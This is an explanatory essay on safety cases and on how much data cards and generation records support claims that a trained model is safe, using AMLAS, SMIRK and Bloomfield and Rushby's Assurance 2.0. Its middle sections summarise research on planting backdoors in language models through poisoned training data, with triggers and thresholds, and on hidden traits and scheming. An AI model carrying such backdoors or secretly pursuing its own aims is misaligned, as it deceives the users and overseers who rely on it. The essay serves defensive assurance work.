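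A company has reason to collect backing evidence even if no regulator will read it. EUROCONTROL's manual describes a safety case as primarily a way for the people accountable for a service to assure themselves that it is safe. This view comes from Lord Cullen, who investigated the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform and considered demonstrating safety to a regulator a secondary purpose.

### The data stage of AMLAS

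*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), describes a method for making safety arguments about training data. It divides the work on a machine-learning component into six stages, from defining the scope of the argument to deployment. Each stage ends with a piece of the safety argument. In the data stage, engineers produce the data and four kinds of document about it.

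| AMLAS document | What it contains | Nearest equivalent for a generated corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirements | What the data must be like | Usually none |
| Justification report | Why such data would allow a model to meet its safety requirements | None |
| Data generation log | Decisions made while collecting, processing and adding to the data, with reasons | Generation record |
| Validation results | Tests of the data against the requirements | Filter error rates and content tests, if the developer has any |

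The requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Relevant data match the conditions in which the system will work, so a scanner for British hospitals needs images like those from the machines those hospitals use. Complete data cover the full range of those conditions. Accuracy includes the quality of labels, and balance is about proportions. Hawkins and colleagues warn about poor balance by citing a model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for women too.

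Engineers can test requirements like these. In one AMLAS example, a system must recognise 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction. This gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check could reveal that the data has no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The engineers would then have to collect such images or justify doing without them.

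In the AMLAS argument, the claim that the data is good enough depends on the claims that the requirements are good enough and that the data meets them. The justification report supports the first of these, and the validation results support the second. The log only provides context, such as whether engineers estimated missing blood pressure readings from patients' ages. A data card is a kind of log, so it can't replace the test results that AMLAS calls for as proof that a corpus is harmless.

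Hawkins and colleagues also write that "it is not possible to claim that the data alone can guarantee" that a model will meet its safety requirements. The data only has to make it possible to build such a model. Later stages test the model itself, partly on verification data that its developers have never seen. Under AMLAS, evidence about the effect of the science corpus would come from these later stages.

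The guidance on simulated data applies most closely to generated text. Engineers should record a simulator's configuration so they can repeat the run, and the simulator may need its own assurance or approval. They should also identify how the simulation differs from the real world and show that the differences do not matter for safety. A language model that writes training text does a similar job to a simulator. By this standard, the science company would need to record examplemodel-large's name and temperature, and would also need evidence about the model itself, such as how often it makes mistakes in chemistry.

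### A pedestrian detector trained on simulated images

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) worked through all six stages of AMLAS for one system and published the full safety case, the code and the data. SMIRK is an emergency brake for a simulated car. When its radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network uses the camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects images that do not resemble the training data, because braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. The system only has to work on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

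Even for this simple setting, Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements. One requires the images to include crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. Another requires the box marking each pedestrian to be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than needed to enclose the pedestrian.

The generation log records how scripts produced the images. The scripts placed each of eight human figures in 616 scenarios, with different speeds, directions and starting points, and each of five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, in 20. The log also lists which figures went into each dataset. The detector trained on three adult figures and one shape, the cylinder. Child figures first appeared in the final verification, so good results on them there could not come from memorising the figures.

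To validate the data, the researchers plotted the distances, positions and sizes of pedestrians and compared the plots with the requirements. They reviewed the scripts and looked at a sample of images by hand. They also compared the figures with Swedish accident statistics, in which women make up 31% of adults and children killed in pedestrian accidents. The researchers raised the share of women in their data to 37.5% to reduce the risk of bias.

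Borg and colleagues judged that the data met its requirements, but the detector then failed a safety requirement of at most one false detection within 80 metres per 1,000 images. It produced about four per 1,000 in internal tests and two in the final verification. Adding the safety cage cut the rate to about one per 8,000 images in internal tests and one per 7,000 in verification. The cage also raised the share of nearby pedestrians the system missed in verification from about 0.2% to 3.2%, still within the 7% limit. The researchers could learn these rates only by testing the model, not from any document about the data.

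The data documents were more useful for explaining the failures. Many of the false detections were cones, spheres and pyramids, and according to the log, the detector had trained on none of these shapes. The safety cage worked poorly at close range, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of close-up images in the training data, so they decided to apply it only to objects at least 10 metres away. If the tutoring model turned out to be unreliable on one topic, a generation record could similarly help the company see whether its filter had removed most of the documents on that topic.

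SMIRK is still only a demonstration and has never controlled a real car. Borg and colleagues expect the data stage to be one of the parts that would change most if it did. They also found that industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply legal liability, which may be one reason complete public safety cases are rare.

### Where the comparison with language models fails

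A simulator gives its user far more control over the output than a language model does. Apart from moving clouds, nothing appears in SMIRK's images unless a script puts it there, whereas a prompt for an explanation of photosynthesis leaves the facts, examples and wording to the model. The log of a simulator run is therefore strong evidence about the images, but a record of prompts and settings is much weaker evidence about the text.

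The simulator also supplies the correct label for every image, because it records which pixels belong to the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues could therefore treat label accuracy as largely built in and check only a sample. A language model supplies no such labels, so an expert has to find the invented facts in the science corpus, and experts may disagree about what counts as one.

The most serious difference is that language model developers rarely have a written, testable data requirement. SMIRK has to recognise pedestrians up to 80 metres away, so its training images must include pedestrians at those distances. The link between the danger, the requirement and the data is clear. If the danger is instead a model that deceives its users, the developer would have to state what a corpus must contain or leave out to prevent that. Removing stories about deception might make the model worse at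 recognising fraud, and even a corpus with no deception in it could carry a trait from its generator.

The science company is in a slightly better position because it can count invented facts. Its limit of 1 document in 200 is easy to test, and the filtered corpus passes with about 1 in 440. But AMLAS also calls for a report that justifies the limit, and the company has nothing to put in it. Nobody has shown that a model will be reliable if 1 document in 200 is wrong and unreliable if 1 in 50 is. The right limit may also depend on which facts are wrong, since a false statement about bleach is more dangerous to a pupil than a false date in the history of astronomy.

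Requirements on training data work better for some dangers than for others. If a model could learn to make a pathogen more dangerous, a developer can require that no document contain laboratory instructions for doing so, then search the corpus for them. Leaving out the instructions limits the model's knowledge fairly directly, although the model might work out some steps from general biology. It is much harder to predict how text will affect a trait such as honesty.

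Negative examples caused difficulties even for SMIRK. These are images of things that are not pedestrians, and the simulated road had almost none. Borg and colleagues had to add cylinders before the detector could tell people from plain shapes. They consider it an open question how to write requirements for negative examples in simulated data. Question-answer corpora have a similar gap if every question has a confident answer. The 20% share of refusals, corrections and hedges in SYNTH's main task can be tested, but a developer using it as a safety requirement would have to explain why 20% is enough.

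AMLAS also focuses on supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct output, and on systems with a defined job. A general-purpose language model learns mainly by predicting text, and its users give it tasks that nobody listed in advance, so a developer could not write a table of 16,856 conditions for it and check each one. AMLAS fits best when someone narrows the job, as the science company does by building a tutor for schools.

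### Evidence about data in frontier safety cases

Safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, rely mostly on testing what the model does. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies of safety cases for AI and sorted the evidence into seven families:

- tests of behaviour and studies with users
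- comparisons with other systems or with people
- mathematical models of risk
- expert judgement
- formal proofs
- data from systems in use
- studies of a model's internal mechanisms

None of these is for records of training data. The nearest entry is "governance and policy artefacts", which covers monitoring dashboards, audit trails and approval records. But that entry is listed under data from systems in use, and a generation record describes events from before the model existed.

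Such records could still have a place in a safety case despite the omission. Lee and colleagues intend their categories to overlap, and they describe a "layered" argument in which the data has to meet its own acceptance criteria, separately from the model and its human oversight. They also list "knowledge-limited" claims, such as that a model cannot infer information outside its training data. A record of that data would be natural evidence for such a claim if it covered every corpus.

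One proposal is that developers judge all evidence by its independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness. A typical data card would do badly on independence because the developer writes it, and on reproducibility if the generator is a hosted model. Behavioural tests often have similar problems. In their review, Lee and colleagues found that many safety cases include red-teaming or audit results without specifying how independent, recent or reproducible those results are.

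In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, York safety researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), one of them from the AMLAS team, criticise frontier safety cases for starting too late. They point out that aircraft engineers judge a plane safe based on engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it stayed in the air during tests. Frontier safety cases, by contrast, mostly justify deploying a finished model by showing that evaluators could not find dangerous behaviour in it.

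A generation record would help fill this gap because it documents decisions made during development. Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument about two dangers: deceptive models and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They divide the controls on each danger into those applied during development, during deployment and after release. Their sources of evidence include Anthropic's research on filtering pretraining data. The record of a synthetic corpus would belong in the development branch, along with the reasons for choosing its generator and the results of its filters.

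The comparison with aircraft is limited because nobody can calculate what a language model will do from a list of its prompts and filters, as engineers can calculate how a thicker wing will behave. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so relying heavily on tests is more reasonable than Feakins and colleagues suggest. Their criticism is strongest for behaviour that tests could miss, such as a hidden preference that appears only under one system prompt. A developer who knows that a corpus came from a model with that preference can test for it.

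In their worked example on weapons, Feakins and colleagues reason that a developer cannot remove all dangerous knowledge from pretraining data because there is too much of it. They would therefore reduce the risk with later training and guardrails, then have someone in charge formally accept the remaining risk. A synthetic corpus could change this argument because a developer that generates its own text can choose the topics and keep every rejected document. The developer still cannot assume that the generator stayed on topic, but it can test for that before training begins.

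Both papers identify a lack of clear standards as a central problem. Lee and colleagues found that developers often claim a system is no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is. Feakins and colleagues call setting "derived safety requirements" one of the most significant challenges for advanced AI. Engineers work out these specific requirements from general obligations, and in other industries the requirements come from established regulations and standards. Without derived safety requirements, a developer cannot write the data requirements that AMLAS would test.

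A separate safety case for the training data alone would be a mistake. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal for a standalone "pretraining safety case" because the stages of development affect one another. The research on hidden traits supports their objection, because a file's effect depended on the training method. AMLAS has a separate argument for data, but within a single safety case that also includes the model and its deployment.

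Developers' existing reports offer little support for an argument about data. Feakins and colleagues treat system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, as implicit risk assessments because the cards outline potential risks and how the company reduced them. Their examples are mostly about model behaviour, such as evidence that a model will not produce content relevant to weapons. Another example is research by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The entries on training data are thin in comparison, as Open Future found. A broad description of data types, with no checksum or named generator, cannot support even the use and production claims.

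A developer could at least make the missing evidence visible. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes software that rejects any claim without a link to evidence unless its writer labels it an assumption, which a person must then approve. The proposal is for arguments drafted with a language model's help, and Moghaddam supports it with worked examples, not a trial. The same rule would suit the science company's case. The company could link its use and production claims to the card and the evaluator's statement, and its content claim to the teacher's count. Until it had compared models trained with and without the corpus, it would have to label the effect claim an assumption and have a named person decide whether to accept it.

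## How much should a data card raise confidence that a model is safe?

A data card is evidence for a claim only if the company would have been less likely to write the same card had the claim been false. The likelihood ratio measures this difference. For evidence E and a claim C, it is:

likelihood ratio = P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless, because it was just as likely either way. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) includes the logarithm of this ratio among its measures of evidential weight, a measure that goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against judging evidence by the final probability alone, since an assessor may have been confident before seeing any evidence.

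### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that, before reading any documentation, an auditor thinks there is a 0.90 probability that the science company's filter ran as described. If it did, the card will almost certainly include an entry describing it (0.98). If it did not, the entry could easily be there anyway (0.60), because an engineer might have described the plan instead of the run, or copied the card of an earlier corpus. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.60, or about 1.63.

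The auditor multiplies the prior odds that the model is safe by this ratio. If the probability was 0.90 before reading the card, the odds were 9 to 1. Multiplying by 1.63 gives 14.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, so the card adds only about 0.04.

Suppose software builds the entry from the run's logs and the company signs it. A false entry would then require faulty or edited logs, so its probability falls from 0.60 to 0.02. The ratio rises to 49 and the auditor's belief to 0.998.

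A school, however, wants to know about the tutoring model. Say the model is free of the habit of inventing facts with probability 0.8 if the filter ran as described and 0.5 if it did not. If f is the probability that the filter ran, then:

P(model lacks the behaviour) = 0.8f + 0.5(1 − f) = 0.5 + 0.3f

| Evidence about the filter | Likelihood ratio | Filter ran as described | Model lacks the behaviour |
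|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Entry in a hand-written card | 1.63 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Signed entry built from logs | 49 | 0.998 | 0.80 |
| Certainty | No limit | 1 | 0.80 |

Even perfect documentation cannot raise confidence that the model is safe above 0.80, because filtering the corpus does not guarantee safe behaviour. The signed entry has a likelihood ratio of 49 for the claim about the filter but only about 1.19 for the claim about the model.

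Research on that weak link would raise confidence more. If the company trained models with and without filtering, and the results justified raising 0.8 to 0.95, confidence in the tutor would reach about 0.91 with no card at all. A signed entry would then add another four percentage points, so documentation raises confidence more once someone has shown that the documented step matters.

The calculation assumes that the card affects confidence in the model's safety only through the filter. This slightly understates the card's value, because a company that documents its data carefully may be careful about other things too, and a reader could reasonably give it some credit for that. The credit should shrink once a law or a conference requires the card, because careless companies will then produce one as well.

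### From what someone measured to what it means

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases and judging how much confidence they deserve. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied it to part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks. As they describe it, the developer first builds a logical argument from evidence to the main claim. Developers and outside critics then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. Finally, someone assesses the remaining doubts and decides whether to accept them. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, one where nobody expects a credible new doubt to change the decision.

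The method separates a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with damage to American bombers in the Second World War. The data came only from planes that returned, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes hit badly in the engine had not come back. He advised putting armour where there were no holes, although the counts had seemed to be a reason to armour the fuselage.

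A data card mostly contains measured claims, such as "a model judge removed 1.16 million documents." From this, the company wants to draw the useful claim that fewer than 1 document in 200 contains an invented fact. The bomber example applies quite closely here, because anyone who reads the finished corpus sees only the documents that passed the judge. If the judge and the generator make the same errors about chemistry, those errors stay in the corpus.

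In a later report, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for this step:

confidence in the useful claim = P(useful claim | measured claim) × confidence in the side-claim

The side-claim states the conditions under which the step is sound. The science company's side-claim might be that the people who measured the judge's error rates used documents from this corpus and knew enough science to label them correctly. If the auditor put the two factors at 0.9 and 0.8, confidence in the useful claim would be 0.72, however well the company had recorded the number of rejected documents.

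### Can anyone trust the numbers?

Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate confidence in a larger piece of argument. They used the two methods that Bloomfield and Rushby recommended at the time. One multiplies the probabilities of the parts, and the other adds up the doubts about them. For a fragment with only seven parts, 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% confidence in each part, which few claims about a language model deserve.

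Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use. Both give lower figures as an argument grows and largely ignore its structure, so adding a second, independent line of evidence could appear to weaken a developer's case. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method distinguishes parts of an argument that support a claim in different ways from parts that each cover a portion of it.

The probabilities have to come from somebody's judgement. Barrett and colleagues had 50 instances of a small OpenAI model play experts such as economists and policy analysts and estimate how likely various defeaters were to hold. The panel gave a 67% chance that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. Ten runs of the procedure gave similar answers, but consistency among copies of one model is weak evidence that they are right. Many practitioners also distrust such figures. In interviews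 cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 people who work on safety cases had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

Bloomfield and Rushby put logic and critical challenge first, and use probabilities mainly to compare arguments. The worked example should be read the same way, so nobody should tell a school that the tutor is 78% safe. But the example shows that replacing a hand-written card with a signed one raises confidence by two points, and that the result hardly depends on the exact values. An auditor who put the chance of a false entry at 30% instead of 60% would still end up below 0.80.

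### How a defeater works

*Assurance 2.0*, the name of the method, is also the title of a manifesto for it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares defeaters to the hazards that engineers look for in a physical system, and recommends the search for them as an antidote to confirmation bias. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a transcript in which the tutor invents a fact about bleach.
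- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for example by showing that an engineer wrote the card from memory.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim, so the evidence may be entirely true.

Once someone raises a defeater, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the argument's main conclusion. The developer can refute the defeater, change the argument or the system, or accept the doubt as a remaining risk if it is minor. Barrett and colleagues want people outside the company to help look for defeaters, because a developer who writes a safety case is trying to reach a particular conclusion.

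Better logs and signatures address undermining defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the card is accurate. The three defeaters below are undercutting, which means they are reasons to doubt that even an accurate card supports the claim that the model is safe. They would therefore remain even if an evaluator had confirmed every entry.

### Harmless-looking text can carry a trait

A data card may correctly report that a judge removed every document with a visible sign of some unwanted trait. The subliminal learning experiments showed that the remaining text can still pass the trait on, especially when the model that generated the text and the model trained on it share a base model.

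In the worked example, the defeater makes the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 equal, because the model is equally likely to have a trait that passes through the filter untouched whether or not the filter ran. The formula then no longer depends on f, and the filter entry's likelihood ratio for the claim about the model is exactly 1. An attestation would prove only that the filter ran, which is irrelevant to whether the model has the trait.

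The generator entry then becomes the useful one. If it lists a model related to the one being trained, the company should examine the generator itself for unwanted traits. This defeater therefore weakens a card that describes only filters much more than one that identifies the generator and its system prompt.

### A few hundred documents can be enough

After filtering, the science corpus still contains about 20,000 faulty documents, which make up only 0.23% of the text. The company may be tempted to argue that such a small share can do little harm.

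In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

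The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter models' training tokens. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests only after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

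The 250 poisoned documents in the experiment all taught the same response to the same trigger. The 20,000 faulty science documents are 80 times as many, but their invented facts about photosynthesis, magnets and the moons of Jupiter do not reinforce one another in that way. A few hundred documents would be dangerous if they all repeated one false statement about mixing cleaning products, or all contained a phrase someone planted in the seed data.

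Such a group of 250 documents would be hard to find among 8.84 million. It would make up about 1 in 35,000, so a reviewer who read 1,000 documents at random would have less than a 3% chance of seeing even one from the group. The company's limit of 1 faulty document in 200 would allow 44,200 faulty documents. If someone wrote the 250 documents to get past the judge, the measured 90% catch rate would not apply to them.

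Later work shows that 250 is not a universal threshold. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports an attempt to plant a more complicated, agentic behaviour in a model with 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after all later training, even with 32 attempts per prompt. When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, the figure was 20%.

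*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) is closer to the science example because its planted text, posted in public discussions, made models prefer one answer to a question without a trigger. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, removed much of the effect. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of it, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors.

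Adding clean examples to a fine-tuning corpus can fail to stop a model from learning from poisoned ones. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes models that learned from poisoned examples to answer someone named Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the behaviour reached a peak rate of 42% to 62% in every run, even when the corpus also had 400,000 clean examples. The models did need a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean examples, one model learned the behaviour from 500 but not from 400.

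A small share or count of faulty documents doesn't prove that a corpus is harmless, and the number that matters depends on the behaviour, the stage of training and what comes afterwards. A card would give better evidence if it reported how many faulty documents remain and whether they resemble one another, since the same 0.23% could be 20,000 unrelated mistakes or 20,000 copies of one mistake.

### True origins and useful text

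A data card can correctly list the generator, prompts and settings without giving any reason to think the text is good to train on. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) examined both where text came from and whether it was good to train on, using text about financial risk at Ericsson, the telecommunications company.

Armstrong trained classifiers to identify which of seven models had written a passage. The main classifier was right 98.7% of the time on the original text, but its accuracy fell to 53.1% after another model paraphrased the passages and to 29.0% after they were rewritten in the style of a company's annual report. Classifiers could still distinguish generated passages from a set of human-written ones almost perfectly in all three cases. An outsider could therefore use such a classifier to check the generator named on a card if the text came straight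 from that generator, but not if the pipeline included a rewriting step. The developer's own record matters more for rewritten corpora because the text is weaker evidence of which model generated it.

Armstrong then tested whether information about the source helps choose training data. In each of three cycles, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters wrote 160 passages, a selection rule kept 80, and the model was trained on those. One rule kept the passages that were hardest for the source classifier to assign to a known source. Another kept those that were most predictable to a separate, fixed model. Armstrong ran each rule five times and measured success by perplexity on 200 human-written paragraphs, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

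All the models got worse. Perplexity rose by an average of 7.37 points per cycle under the source rule, 7.54 under the predictability rule, and 7.39 in three runs with random selection. The two main rules shared only about 36 of the 80 passages they picked, so similar data does not explain the similar results.

This does not prove that the rules are equally good. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.8 to +1.3 points per cycle, and the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.5 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The study also used one small model and measured prediction, not safety.

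The experiment is also an imperfect test of data cards because its source rule relied on a classifier's uncertainty, whereas a card would record the actual generator. One model wrote all 160 passages in each cycle, so an accurate record of the generator would have been the same for every passage and could not have been used to rank them. The same is true of the science corpus, where "Written by examplemodel-large at a temperature of 0.7" describes the 200,000 faulty documents as accurately as the 9.8 million sound ones. The defeater therefore holds even without the experiment, and only a test of the content or of the trained model can rebut it.

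### Are tests enough?

If documents give such weak support, there is a good case for testing the tutor and treating the data card as an appendix. Suppose a test with thousands of questions about household chemicals has a 95% chance of a clean result if the tutor does not invent facts and a 30% chance if it does. A clean result would raise confidence from 0.77 to 0.91, far more than a perfect card could.

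A test also measures the combined effect of everything the model learned from, including corpora that nobody documented. Later training can remove much of what the model learned from a corpus, as it did in the propaganda experiments, and a record made before that training cannot reflect the change. Paperwork also has drawbacks. Feakins and colleagues, who defend safety cases, warn of "paper safety", in which a case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already wanted to do. Greenblatt, a critic they discuss, thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead of writing such cases.

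However, a test can only find problems that someone thought to test for. A backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so typical evaluations can miss the backdoor, as Souly and colleagues note. Suppose an unsound tutor would invent facts only when a particular phrase from the generator's system prompt is present. An ordinary test might then have a 95% chance of a clean result if the tutor is sound and a 90% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.06, almost the same as for the hand-written card, so a clean result would also raise confidence only to 0.78.

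A record of the system prompt would let the company rerun the test with the phrase included. If an unsound tutor had a 20% chance of passing that version, a pass would raise confidence to 0.94. Almost all of this increase would come from the test result, but without the record nobody would have known which phrase to try.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally against relying on tests. If a system runs for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failure. Aircraft software must have a critical failure rate of no more than about one in a billion hours, and showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Regulators accept much shorter tests because they already have strong reasons to think that the software contains few or no critical faults. Someone who is 95% confident of this beforehand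 can, after n hours without failure, reasonably expect about 10n more.

For aircraft, that prior confidence comes from design rules, reviews and mathematical proofs. A record of a language model's training data cannot provide as much confidence, since it may change the probability of bad behaviour by only a percentage point or two. The argument shows that tests need support from other evidence, but it does not show that data cards are strong enough to provide that support.

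What records can offer is variety. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, additional evidence E₂ strengthens a claim most when it would be surprising given only the earlier evidence E₁, but expected if the claim is also true:

P(C | E₂ and E₁) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

After 20 clean results on chemistry questions, another clean result adds little confidence that the model is safe. A search of the generation logs that finds no documents with a repeated false claim can add more, because it could have revealed a different kind of problem.

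If the company can describe a danger in advance, its confidence that the model is safe from that danger should come mostly from tests. It still has good reason to keep a full generation record, because it can run a new test later but cannot recover a system prompt that it has deleted.

### What a blank field should count for

Suppose the card has no entry for the filter. In the worked example, the probability of this is 0.02 if the filter ran as described and 0.40 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.05, so the auditor's belief that the filter ran as described falls from 0.90 to 0.31, and confidence that the model is safe falls from 0.77 to 0.59. Not finding an entry lowers confidence by 18 points, whereas finding one raised it by only one point, because the auditor already expected it to be there.

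A blank field lowers confidence so much only because nearly every company that ran the filter would have filled it in. If the form were voluntary, perhaps half of those companies would leave the field blank, as would 70% of the companies that didn't run the filter. The ratio of those two rates is about 0.71, so confidence in the model would fall by just one point, to 0.76. If the form doesn't ask about filters at all, a card that doesn't mention them should not change confidence.

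When a field is blank or marked "unknown", an auditor should also consider how easily the developer could have filled it in. The requested temperature is in a settings file, so its absence suggests carelessness or reluctance to disclose it. A company doesn't know the weights behind a hosted model, so an honest "unknown" should lower the auditor's confidence only as much as the missing information warrants. Penalizing both omissions equally would encourage companies to guess.

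Chang and Zhu, who audited the synthetic speech pipeline, want missing details to stay visible instead of being replaced by a default value. A gap in the record is consistent with several possible histories, and no later analysis of the record can determine which one happened. For example, a later batch of recordings in that pipeline had no record of a speech-recognition check, so a reader cannot know whether the check never ran or its result was lost.

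In Assurance 2.0 terms, a blank field in a data card leaves a claim unsupported but doesn't make it false. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats open defeaters similarly. It lists several in its own example case, including that nobody had derived the target of 1 in 10,000, and explains that an unresolved defeater shows where the case needs more evidence or argument, not that the case will fail.

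Developers could document these doubts as systematically as they document data. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a format for this, modelled partly on data cards. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria, grouped under the questions what, when, who, why, where and how. A card records how someone found the doubt, which part of the system it affects, how serious it is, what risk remains after any remedy and what should prompt a reassessment. The science company might write a card about the possibility that its provider switched the generator's weights on 11 March, and include a plan to compare documents from before and after that date. Gohar and colleagues tried the format on two case studies but have not yet tested it with other users.

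### Refuting a safety claim

A data card is often stronger evidence against its developer's safety claims than for them, because the developer has an obvious motive to report that a filter worked and much less motive to invent facts that damage its case.

Suppose the safety case includes the claim that an unrelated model wrote the corpus, and the auditor believes this with probability 0.90. The card, however, lists a generator built on the same base model as the tutor. If the claim were true, the entry would have to be a clerical error, which has a probability of perhaps 0.01. If the claim were false, a company filling in the card honestly would probably list the generator, say with probability 0.60. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/60, which lowers the auditor's probability for the claim from 0.90 to 0.13. The auditor can make this update without a signature or log, but should still ask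 the company whether the entry is a mistake.

Test results on a card can have the same effect. If the company requires fewer than 1 faulty document in 200 and its card reports that a teacher found 30 in a random sample of 2,000, that is strong evidence against the content claim, because a corpus at the limit would be expected to produce only 10.

Refuting part of the argument does not show that the tutor is dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that when a supporting claim is false, the claim above it becomes unsupported but could still be true for another reason. A tutor trained on text from a related model may not have picked up any of that model's traits. The company would have to test the tutor for its generator's known traits or retrain it on a different corpus.
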